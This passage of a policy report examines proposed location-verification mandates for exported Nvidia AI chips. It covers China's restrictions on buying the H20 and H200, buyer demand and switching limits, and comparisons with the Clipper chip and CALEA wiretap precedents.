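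This is good evidence that an AI chip can respond to a landmark server, but weaker evidence that the system would catch smugglers. Alphabet controls its data centres and wants its tracking to work, whereas the owner of a smuggled chip wants it to fail. The trade associations were right that checking whether the system works against smugglers requires a different kind of test.

In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny and Newsroom America relay the interview. If Foster is right, Nvidia was privately confident that it could build safeguards its trade association had publicly called potentially infeasible.

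His account deserves some caution because he is a cosponsor of the bill, he said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. He also did not ask why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily. The two positions may not conflict, since an engineer can be sure that a chip will respond to a signal while a trade association doubts that the responses would be reliable worldwide.

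There is less evidence about cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the Bureau of Industry and Security $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That is far less than the value of the chips that smugglers reportedly moved in a single quarter of 2025. Ten extra employees is also a small staff for a worldwide system of audits, so companies would presumably have to do most of the checking.

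The budget office did not include costs to Nvidia and its customers in the $12 million. Nobody has a right to a licence to export advanced AI chips, so under federal budget law a new condition on a licence does not count as a mandate on private companies. The office did count the cost to companies that need no licence but would have to answer Commerce's requests for information, and it expected that cost to stay below the official threshold of $214 million a year.

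The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, compared the bill's options in September 2026 and found timed signals the most cost-effective, according to Bot Mutiny. This is plausible, because one landmark can check many chips automatically, while an auditor must visit each data centre and count the machines. The method the industry attacked most strongly may therefore be the cheapest for it to adopt, at least where the chips are online. MIT Technology Review also considered timed signals the hardest option to circumvent.

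Nvidia has since moved towards adopting it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the software could help to prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, it announced a larger export-control programme (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that, under the programme, Nvidia will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. Faisal identifies these providers as neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and reports that they will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track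 processors for US government audits.

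## How buyers and rival chipmakers have responded, 2025 to 2026

No American law yet requires an AI chip to report its location, so nobody can be sure how buyers would respond to a chip that had to. The closest evidence comes from China, whose internet regulator accused Nvidia in July 2025 of selling chips that could be tracked and shut down from abroad. Chinese authorities have since kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China buy, though fear of hidden controls is only one possible reason.

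### The accusation against the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip in late 2023 to comply with American export limits. It had 15% to 30% of the performance of the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, but brought in 80% of the company's Chinese revenue, according to 德正 (2025), a reporter for the German broadcaster DW. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion as a result, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*.

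The Trump administration reversed itself in mid-July. On 15 July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim of the reversal was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* reports that some senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting.

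Six days later, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain back doors and recommended Chinese chips for people in sensitive jobs. The same month, the White House published an AI plan that proposed using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of hostile countries. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting documents.

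Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "already mature", but it gave no technical evidence. It may have been thinking of the experts who told Reuters in May that much of the technology for location checks was already in Nvidia's chips. If so, it overstated their claim, because a chip can have the parts needed for a tracking system even if no one has built the system.

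Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). This clearly denied remote shutdown but was less clear about location, which a landmark server can estimate without controlling the chip. The following week Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the blog post that cites Clipper. In it Nvidia objected to controls wired into the hardware but defended optional software that customers know about and control. That left room for Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software the company announced four months later.

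The summons was not a penalty, and the Cybersecurity Law's maximum fine for failing to fix security flaws in a product was only 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was the bigger threat. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. Private companies also became wary of Micron, although the ruling did not bind them.

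When the regulator made its accusation, the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for less than three months and, as Tang noted, had not advanced. The episode therefore shows that merely proposing a tracking requirement can give a rival government a reason, or an excuse, to discourage purchases, but not how customers would respond to a chip that had a tracking mechanism. Dropping the bill might not have satisfied the regulator, which also complained about functions it believed Nvidia had already developed.

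### What Chinese authorities told companies

The pressure on buyers seems to have started before the public accusation. According to Notebookcheck, within a week of Lutnick's interview the regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders. It cited security, but the people describing the guidance said Lutnick's remarks had prompted it. In August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that a range of firms had received notices discouraging use of the chip, most strongly for government and national security work, including work done by private companies.

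In September the regulator told companies to stop testing another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Nvidia had also designed this workstation chip to stay within the American limits. An early version of a Financial Times story described the instruction as a ban on all of Nvidia's AI chips, and some accounts repeat that description. The newspaper removed the word "all" the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

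Meanwhile, Chinese authorities were reserving part of the market for domestic chipmakers. CRN Asia's *Does Beijing's Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?* describes an August 2025 rule that publicly owned data centres should buy at least half their chips from Chinese companies. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that by November, new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered those less than 30% complete to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.

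The H200 was more tempting than the H20, with about six times the performance. In early January 2026, The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that China would soon let companies buy it for commercial use but bar the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure from using it on security grounds. Washington formally approved the exports a few days later. Chinese officials then told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted and told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary, without giving reasons. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

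The ban softened in July 2026, when officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running a trained model). By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

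Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If they were all H200s, at the $27,000 each that Reuters reported in January, it sold about 90,000. The chips stuck in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia had little reason to send more with so many already stuck at the border.

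### What the companies wanted to buy

Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia chips throughout this period. Reuters collected most of the figures from unnamed people in the trade. Its figures appear in The Standard's report, DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025), and BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) gives the figure for the RTX Pro 6000D.

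| Nvidia product | Sign of Chinese demand | What held sales back |
|---|---|---|
| H20, July 2025 | Nvidia ordered 300,000 more from its manufacturer | Chinese guidance against buying |
| RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | Several companies planned to buy tens of thousands | Chinese order to cancel |
| H200, around the start of 2026 | Orders for more than 2 million | Chinese import limits, American licence terms and an inventory of 700,000 |
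| RTX Pro 5500, October 2026 | Orders for more than 6 million | Nvidia's production, at most 3 million worldwide in 2027 |

These order figures are probably higher than actual demand. Nvidia told some partners to expect only 5% to 10% of the RTX Pro 5500 cards they had asked for, and customers who expect to receive so few have good reason to order more than they need.

Prices in the unofficial market are harder to inflate. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier and over four times the cost of eight chips at $27,000 each, though a server has other expensive parts. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with the banned Blackwell chips. Buyers would be unlikely to pay this much if they expected a foreign government to switch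 the equipment off.

Some resellers also knew about a cruder form of tracking. Wccftech relayed supply-chain claims that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers were hiding smartphone-sized trackers in the packaging, and that many Chinese resellers had received such shipments. Because these trackers were in the packaging, not the chips, they could follow a delivery but would be useless once someone unpacked the server and threw away the box. Resellers evidently continued the trade anyway, though this is weak evidence of how they would respond to controls built into the chips.

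### Why China limited its purchases

The best evidence that Chinese officials really feared built-in controls is which buyers they restricted most. The guidance against the H20 was strictest for government and security work, and the January plan for the H200 would have excluded the army and critical infrastructure. A government that thought an American official might be able to stop the chips would protect these users first. But the same officials were prepared to let China's largest internet companies train their models on H200s, so they seem to have seen the danger as something to manage rather than a reason to keep the chips out entirely.

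China's policy of favouring its own chipmakers explains more of the pattern. The rule for state-funded data centres covered all foreign AI chips, including AMD's and Intel's, whereas the July accusation was about one Nvidia product. The Decoder also reports that officials were considering a quota requiring H200 buyers to buy some Chinese chips as well. The quota would guarantee customers for Huawei, but it would not make the H200s any more secure if they had a kill switch.

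The preference for Chinese chips in inference fits industrial policy too, since Chinese chips were less competitive for training. It could also fit a fear of shutdown, because losing inference chips would force a company to close a service people were already using, while losing training chips would delay its next model. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell which mattered more.

American policy gave China another reason to avoid dependence on American chips. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, describes a worry that the chip would make China's AI industry dependent on a foreign supply that Washington could restrict at any time. Chinese buyers had seen the United States block the H20 in April 2025 and allow it again in July, so they had reason to think supplies were unreliable even if they did not believe the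 chips contained a hidden kill switch. A kill switch would make the problem worse, because Washington could then threaten chips China had already bought as well as future deliveries.

The export limits also reduced sales directly. Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China, and it could sell the H200 only under conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the chips also had to pass through a US testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Suspicious buyers might not have liked that detour, although none of the reported Chinese instructions mentioned it.

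Performance mattered mainly for the weaker products. Some companies decided not to order the RTX Pro 6000D before the regulator stepped in, and some were waiting for a faster Nvidia chip, the B30A, which would need American approval. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* reports that regulators had concluded that Chinese chips now equalled or beat the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. The regulators had asked Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which had an interest in the result, to report on how their products compared.

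The conclusion was at least arguable for the H20. According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, it had about the same processing power as Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, though it had more memory and could move data in and out of that memory faster. The conclusion does not hold for the H200, whose capabilities Chinese chips had still not matched in November 2026, according to Reuters.

Industrial policy and the fear of being cut off seem to have shaped these responses more than the fear of tracking. China tightened its restrictions in January 2026 and had loosened them by July, with no reported change in what Nvidia's chips could do. Reuters also said the January ban might have been a bargaining tactic before talks with Washington. The security complaint may have been sincere, but it was also convenient for a government that already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. No big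 commercial buyer is known to have turned Nvidia down because of it.

### Buyers outside China

The response of buyers in other countries is better evidence about a tracking mandate, because most of their governments are not trying to replace American chips with their own. There is no well-documented case of a large buyer in the Gulf, South-East Asia, Europe or India refusing American AI chips because of tracking or security conditions. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of a mandate, but most of the conditions so far have been written promises by companies rather than functions in the chip.

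The Gulf states have accepted conditions of this kind. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The authorisation doesn't show that either company bought the chips, but both had sought them knowing that Washington would want to supervise their use.

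Malaysia went further and took on some of the enforcement. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country. Malaysia did this under American pressure over smuggling, so the rule is better evidence of how badly the country wanted to keep its supply of chips than of what its data centre operators think of tracking.

In late 2026, Nvidia itself imposed more demanding conditions. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. This is a much heavier burden than answering a timed signal for a provider that rents most of its chips to Chinese companies, since it may have to turn away its best customers. One reaction was "It will definitely hurt business", which is a complaint about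 losing customers rather than about distrust of the hardware.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a requirement that certain overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are. This could become a more direct test, but it is too early to tell whether any of the providers will buy fewer chips because of it.

### Whether buyers could switch

A buyer who wanted to avoid all American rules would probably have to turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, but Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, which suggests Kessler's estimate was low or production was growing fast. Even if Huawei met that target, it would make only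 as many 910Cs in all of 2026 as there are H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but it is constrained because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones do less computing per unit of energy.

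Comparing single sites is a rough method because a country can spread its chips over many smaller data centres, so China's total may be less far behind than 7% implies. But the orders for Nvidia cards also suggest that China is behind, because Chinese companies would hardly have asked for six million workstation cards if they could have bought all the Chinese data-centre chips they needed.

The shortage matters more for customers in other countries, who would have to compete with Chinese companies for whatever Huawei makes. Kessler expected most or all of the 2025 output to stay in China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

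## Where the comparison between Clipper and AI chips holds and where it fails

Most foreign customers can't give up Nvidia now because Chinese chips are too scarce. People who cite Clipper as a warning usually predict a slower shift, in which customers come to distrust American chips with built-in controls and leave once they have an alternative. Others think Clipper was a badly designed control and that a better one could succeed. Many people on both sides have a stake in the outcome.

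### Who makes the comparison

In an August 2025 post that brought up Clipper, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, concluded that hard-coded controls are "always a bad idea". Nvidia would have to build any such control and would lose sales if customers objected. The post is mostly about kill switches, which the Chip Security Act would not require, and it makes an exception for optional monitoring software. Nvidia's own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, will no longer be optional for specialist cloud providers outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

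Reber also misdescribed Clipper's best-known flaw when he wrote that it could let malicious parties tamper with the software. Blaze found a way for the owner of an escrowed device to stop the police from listening in, which gave nobody access to anyone else's calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long campaigned against encryption back doors, makes a similar mistake in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Its main worry about AI chips, which does not depend on the mistake, is that a flaw in the location mechanism could also expose the systems of American and allied governments, because they use the same chips that Nvidia exports.

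Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma are more concerned with lost business. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they argue that built-in controls would give foreign competitors "the ability to sell trust". They say the paper was funded by general support to CSIS, and they name no sponsor with an interest in chips. They do accept some location checks. They would have NIST test the technology first, and would offer easier access to American chips to customers who volunteered for verification.

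China's state broadcaster has also used the comparison. CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025) claims that the US government wanted Clipper in "all electronic devices", but the standard covered communications over the telephone system, and no private buyer had to use it. The article appeared while Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

Supporters of chip mechanisms have interests too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies for the bill, and GeoComply (2026), which urged Congress to pass it, sells location-checking technology. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat Clipper as a warning that people will reject hardware surveillance without strong protections against government abuse, and they call for more research in their own field. The Washington think tank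 CNAS calls Clipper "infamous" in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) and asks the government to fund better designs.

### Did foreign firms sell alternatives to Clipper?

The CSIS paper's most specific historical claim is that European and Asian firms began selling alternatives to Clipper on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, while American companies lost business. The paper names none of these firms, and there is little support for the claim in the record of the 1990s.

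Brokat, the best-documented example of a foreign company that gained, sold 128-bit encryption to German banks because their customers' American browsers supported only 40 bits. Most of the other foreign companies that worried American industry had the same advantage. That advantage came from the export limits and had little to do with the escrowed Clipper phone, which AT&T sold mainly to American governments. The easiest alternatives to Clipper were American, since AT&T sold the same phone without the chip.

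The closest thing to evidence for the claim is Utimaco's advertisement about escrow, but Hoffman and colleagues recorded it in 1999, after the US government had spent years promoting key recovery.

Customers could see that a 40-bit product was weaker, whereas a location check need not make an AI chip any slower. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects extra components and higher power use, but after a software update, a chip can answer a timed signal with one digital signature. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The closest modern equivalent of the 40-bit browser is the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy export limits that already exist, whether or not chips are tracked.

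### Copying programs and building chips

PGP was software, so a single copy could be duplicated for users worldwide. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI's data and algorithms are just as easy to duplicate, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one customer can have. According to CSIS, designing a leading AI chip costs $500 million or more, and the designer then has to find a factory that can make it.

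AI chips also have far fewer potential suppliers than encryption did. By 1999, foreign programmers were selling or giving away hundreds of encryption products. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacturing, and ASML makes machines essential to producing them. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit from distrust of American chips, but none of them sells AI chips on a scale close to Nvidia's.

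Washington also has some power over foreign chipmakers that it never had over Brokat. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule lets it restrict certain goods that foreign companies make with American tools or software. American rules might therefore still apply to a new European designer's chips. CNAS warns that using this power gives foreign companies a reason to remove American technology from their supply chains.

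The best reply is that one large rival would be enough. China's government is trying to create one, and CSIS says the government used earlier American controls to justify investment in the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. The effort has been difficult. CSIS also repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, which it would hardly have needed to do if Chinese factories could have made them. But a mandate might last for decades, so Chinese factories could matter even if they don't catch up soon.

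Renting makes hardware slightly more like software, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. But nobody can copy the chip as they could software, and one customer's use leaves less computing for others. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

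### How many buyers could switch

The supply of alternative chips matters as much as buyers' distrust, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose foreign buyers want 100 units of AI chips. After the United States requires a location check, buyers of 30 units would rather switch to suppliers without one, but those suppliers can spare only 8. American companies lose sales of 8 units for now, while the buyers of the other 22 object to the check but still buy American chips.

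The loss is whichever is smaller, the number of units that buyers want to switch or the number that rivals can spare:

| Units rivals can spare | Units buyers want to switch | American sales lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 8 |
| 16 | 30 | 16 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |

If demand stays the same and the rivals' spare output doubles every year, American companies lose all 30 units within two years, or within six if that output grows by 25% a year. But demand for AI chips is also growing. If foreign buyers wanted 200 units by the time rivals could spare 16, American companies would lose only 8% of the market.

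A supplier that already sells everything it makes has no spare chips, so a customer who switches to it takes chips from somebody else, who may then have to buy American. Huawei seems to be close to this position. Nvidia's chips are scarce too. According to Faisal, Nvidia now makes specialist cloud providers hand over lists of their customers before it allocates any chips, and it can take chips back if a data centre is late. Nvidia might therefore lose eight sales to Huawei and immediately sell the same chips to the next customers in the queue.

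The number of purchases that buyers want to shift to rivals, here 30, can also change. It would fall if the rivals' chips were slow or hard to program, and rise if hackers broke into the location system. The 22 purchases that rivals can't supply would also encourage them to build more factories, so the mandate itself could help raise the number they can supply above 8.

Unlike AI chips, free software such as PGP had no supply limit, so millions of people could have it the same day if they wanted it. Most people never bothered to install it, whereas a buyer determined to avoid American AI chips may be unable to find any others.

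### Voluntary purchases and legal requirements

Clipper had to attract customers who could legally buy something else. Some later accounts obscure this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, for example, says the proposal "mandated" its access mechanism. The Chip Security Act would give exporters no such choice. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

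AT&T's customers could avoid Clipper by ordering a different American model, but a mandate on AI chips would leave foreign customers no such option. Clipper's poor sales are therefore weak evidence of how many chips Nvidia would sell under a mandate.

A US mandate on AI chips would bind only the seller, and the customer could still buy a foreign chip. The 1990s export limits are a better precedent for this than Clipper because they were compulsory and bound only American sellers. Over the years they were in force, American companies kept most of the general software market but lost some sales of specialist security products.

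A function might also cause more suspicion if the government requires it than if a company offers it. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for companies that sell American AI technology, makes this argument in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but he argues that a mandate would create an impression of US government control. He predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free".

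Foreign chipmakers would probably advertise that their chips are free of US-mandated controls. Foreign encryption companies used similar slogans in the 1990s, and such slogans were easy to make. It is much harder to tell how many customers would give up a faster chip because of a slogan.

### What the control reveals

Clipper let police with the right keys listen to conversations. A timed signal from an AI chip would show only where the chip is, to within about 50 miles according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and not what work it is doing. This is the clearest difference between the two, and it removes the objection that mattered most to Clipper's privacy critics. The group also says the chip companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

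Foreign buyers may still expect the control to grow. Flynn complained in March 2026 that the bill then before the House committee raised the possibility of "workload verification", or checks on what a chip is computing. Huizenga's June text does not mention it. But O'Gara and colleagues, who favour chip mechanisms, discuss workload checks, limits on how many chips can work together, and chips that need a licence to run. They describe such research as a way to give policymakers future options. That is a reasonable aim for researchers, but suspicious buyers fear that policymakers will use those options.

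Nvidia's software collects server telemetry, the operating data that machines report about themselves, as well as signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location is harmless compared with the power readings that data centres already collect, which could reveal when a company is training a model. That comparison is fair, but it is less reassuring to a customer whose supplier requires software that can monitor both location and power use.

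Political debate can obscure these distinctions. CGTN said the bill included "provisions for a remote kill switch", but the original text only asked officials to study ways of modifying the functions of smuggled chips. Clipper had a similar problem, because officials could not persuade the public that its safeguards were as good as they said.

### Secret and open designs

Clipper's escrow depended on keeping the Skipjack algorithm secret, but everyone can know how a location check's signal works, because its security depends only on a private key inside each chip. Martin reports that Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project.

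*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious open design. A small security processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, inside a case that disables the chip if somebody tries to open it. Anyone could inspect the processor's code. It would send nothing out without the owner's permission and accept new rules only if enough of a fixed group of parties had signed them.

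If, for example, five governments held signing keys and a rule needed three signatures, the US government could not impose one alone. Clipper divided each key between two agencies, but both belonged to the same administration. Petrie and colleagues also propose letting owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, so that later updates could not steadily tighten the restrictions.

Nobody has built this system to the standard it would need. The proposal says that the research would probably take several years and that it is uncertain how secure the result could be. It describes a demonstration unit, then in development, that would cost less than $5,000 and was not intended to meet all the security requirements.

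Publishing a design also does not prove that the chip in a customer's server matches it. O'Gara and colleagues note that the complexity of modern chips makes hidden circuits harder to find, and Petrie and colleagues suggest random inspections of the supply chain. Five outside reviewers approved Clipper, but their approval did not make it popular.

Openness also makes enforcement harder. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the chip's owner would control the location software, which should please honest customers. But a smuggler who bought a chip would control it too. He could not forge the chip's signature without its private key, but he could turn the software off. NIST wanted Clipper in hardware because users can alter software, and a software location check has some of the weakness NIST was trying to avoid.

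### What the buyer gets

Customers accept hardware that restricts them if they like the product. CNAS gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks. It helps stop people, including the phone's owner, from installing unauthorised software, but it also protects the owner's data and makes the phone less attractive to thieves. Clipper's buyers got strong encryption, but they could also get that without escrow.

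A location check does little for a chip's owner directly, and its main value is that it may help the owner get chips at all. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

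Manufacturers got a similar benefit from Clipper, since they could more easily export products that contained the chip. With AI chips, the customer gets the benefit, which ought to make acceptance more likely.

Rudometkin was less happy about the wider system of controls. He called the new rules on renting out chips "another hurdle" and worried about "vilifying an entire region". His customers would accept a check to escape a restriction that Washington had imposed, so their cooperation would not mean they trusted it. They might leave if another supplier could offer good chips without the check or the restriction.

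Supporters also hope that the US government would relax its export rules in return for location checks. O'Gara and colleagues share this hope but caution that officials might need extremely high confidence in the checks before relaxing any existing controls. The checks seem more likely to help avoid new restrictions than to remove existing ones.

### A wiretap law that lasted

Congress passed a different kind of mandate, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), in October 1994, eight months after the government approved the Clipper standard. CALEA required American telephone companies to build their networks so that they could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order. A company employee had to be involved in turning on each tap. The company had to decrypt a call only if it had provided the encryption and could undo it. Congress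 authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

CALEA, which is still in force, is a good counterexample to the claim that people always reject built-in government access. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. The law gives police the content of calls, which is far more sensitive than the location of a chip, yet customers did not abandon their phone companies over it. They had little opportunity to, because every American telephone company had the same duty, wherever it bought its equipment.

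The precedent of wiretap functions in telephone exchanges is less helpful on exports. Many foreign governments wanted these functions for their own police, so a manufacturer that built them in was not at an obvious disadvantage abroad. A location check on an AI chip would serve American policy. A data centre in Malaysia might accept the check to get the chip, but the Malaysian government would gain much less from it than from a wiretap function its own police could use.

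CALEA also supports the security half of the Clipper argument. In 2024, hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into several US telecommunications companies. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. That December, officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

In an earlier and more direct case, in 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated interception functions in Vodafone's Greek exchanges and tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. CALEA did not apply in Greece, but the functions had the same purpose as those it requires.

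The hackers in the American case also stole data that had nothing to do with wiretaps, so we cannot blame the mandate for the whole breach. But both cases show that attackers will use access built for the police. For AI chips, the damage would depend on the mechanism. Someone who broke into a location system might find out where valuable computers are or falsify reports, while someone who gained control of a kill switch could shut the computers down.

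### Lost sales and lost coverage

People who cite Clipper often conflate two risks. American companies may lose sales because buyers choose other chips or buy fewer. The government may also lose coverage, with its control reaching a smaller share of the computing that officials are meant to monitor. Nvidia has more reason to worry about sales, and Congress about coverage.

In the earlier example, American companies still sell 92 of the 100 units. Suppose smugglers take 10 of the 92 to China and disable the location software. Sales stay at 92, but the control now covers only 82. Officials would know from the missing signals that something was wrong with those 10, but not where they had gone.

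Smuggled chips are not lost sales for Nvidia, because somebody pays the company for each chip before it disappears. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a figure from analysts of up to 1.5 million. These estimates are too far apart to give a reliable total.

The 1990s policies lost coverage in the same way. When AT&T sold a phone without Clipper, it still made the sale, but police lost the access the chip would have given them. Phone companies lost few if any customers because of CALEA, but the law covered a shrinking share of communications as people moved to encrypted messaging apps outside its scope.

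Sales can also fall without any loss of coverage. A European company that dislikes the location check might postpone a data centre and buy no chips from anyone. Nvidia would lose the order, but no unmonitored chips would come into use. The same would be true if it bought from a supplier in an allied country with the same rule.

A switch to Huawei could cause both losses, but only if Huawei made extra chips to fill the order. If Huawei would have sold those chips to someone else anyway, the switch would not increase the world's supply of unmonitored computing.
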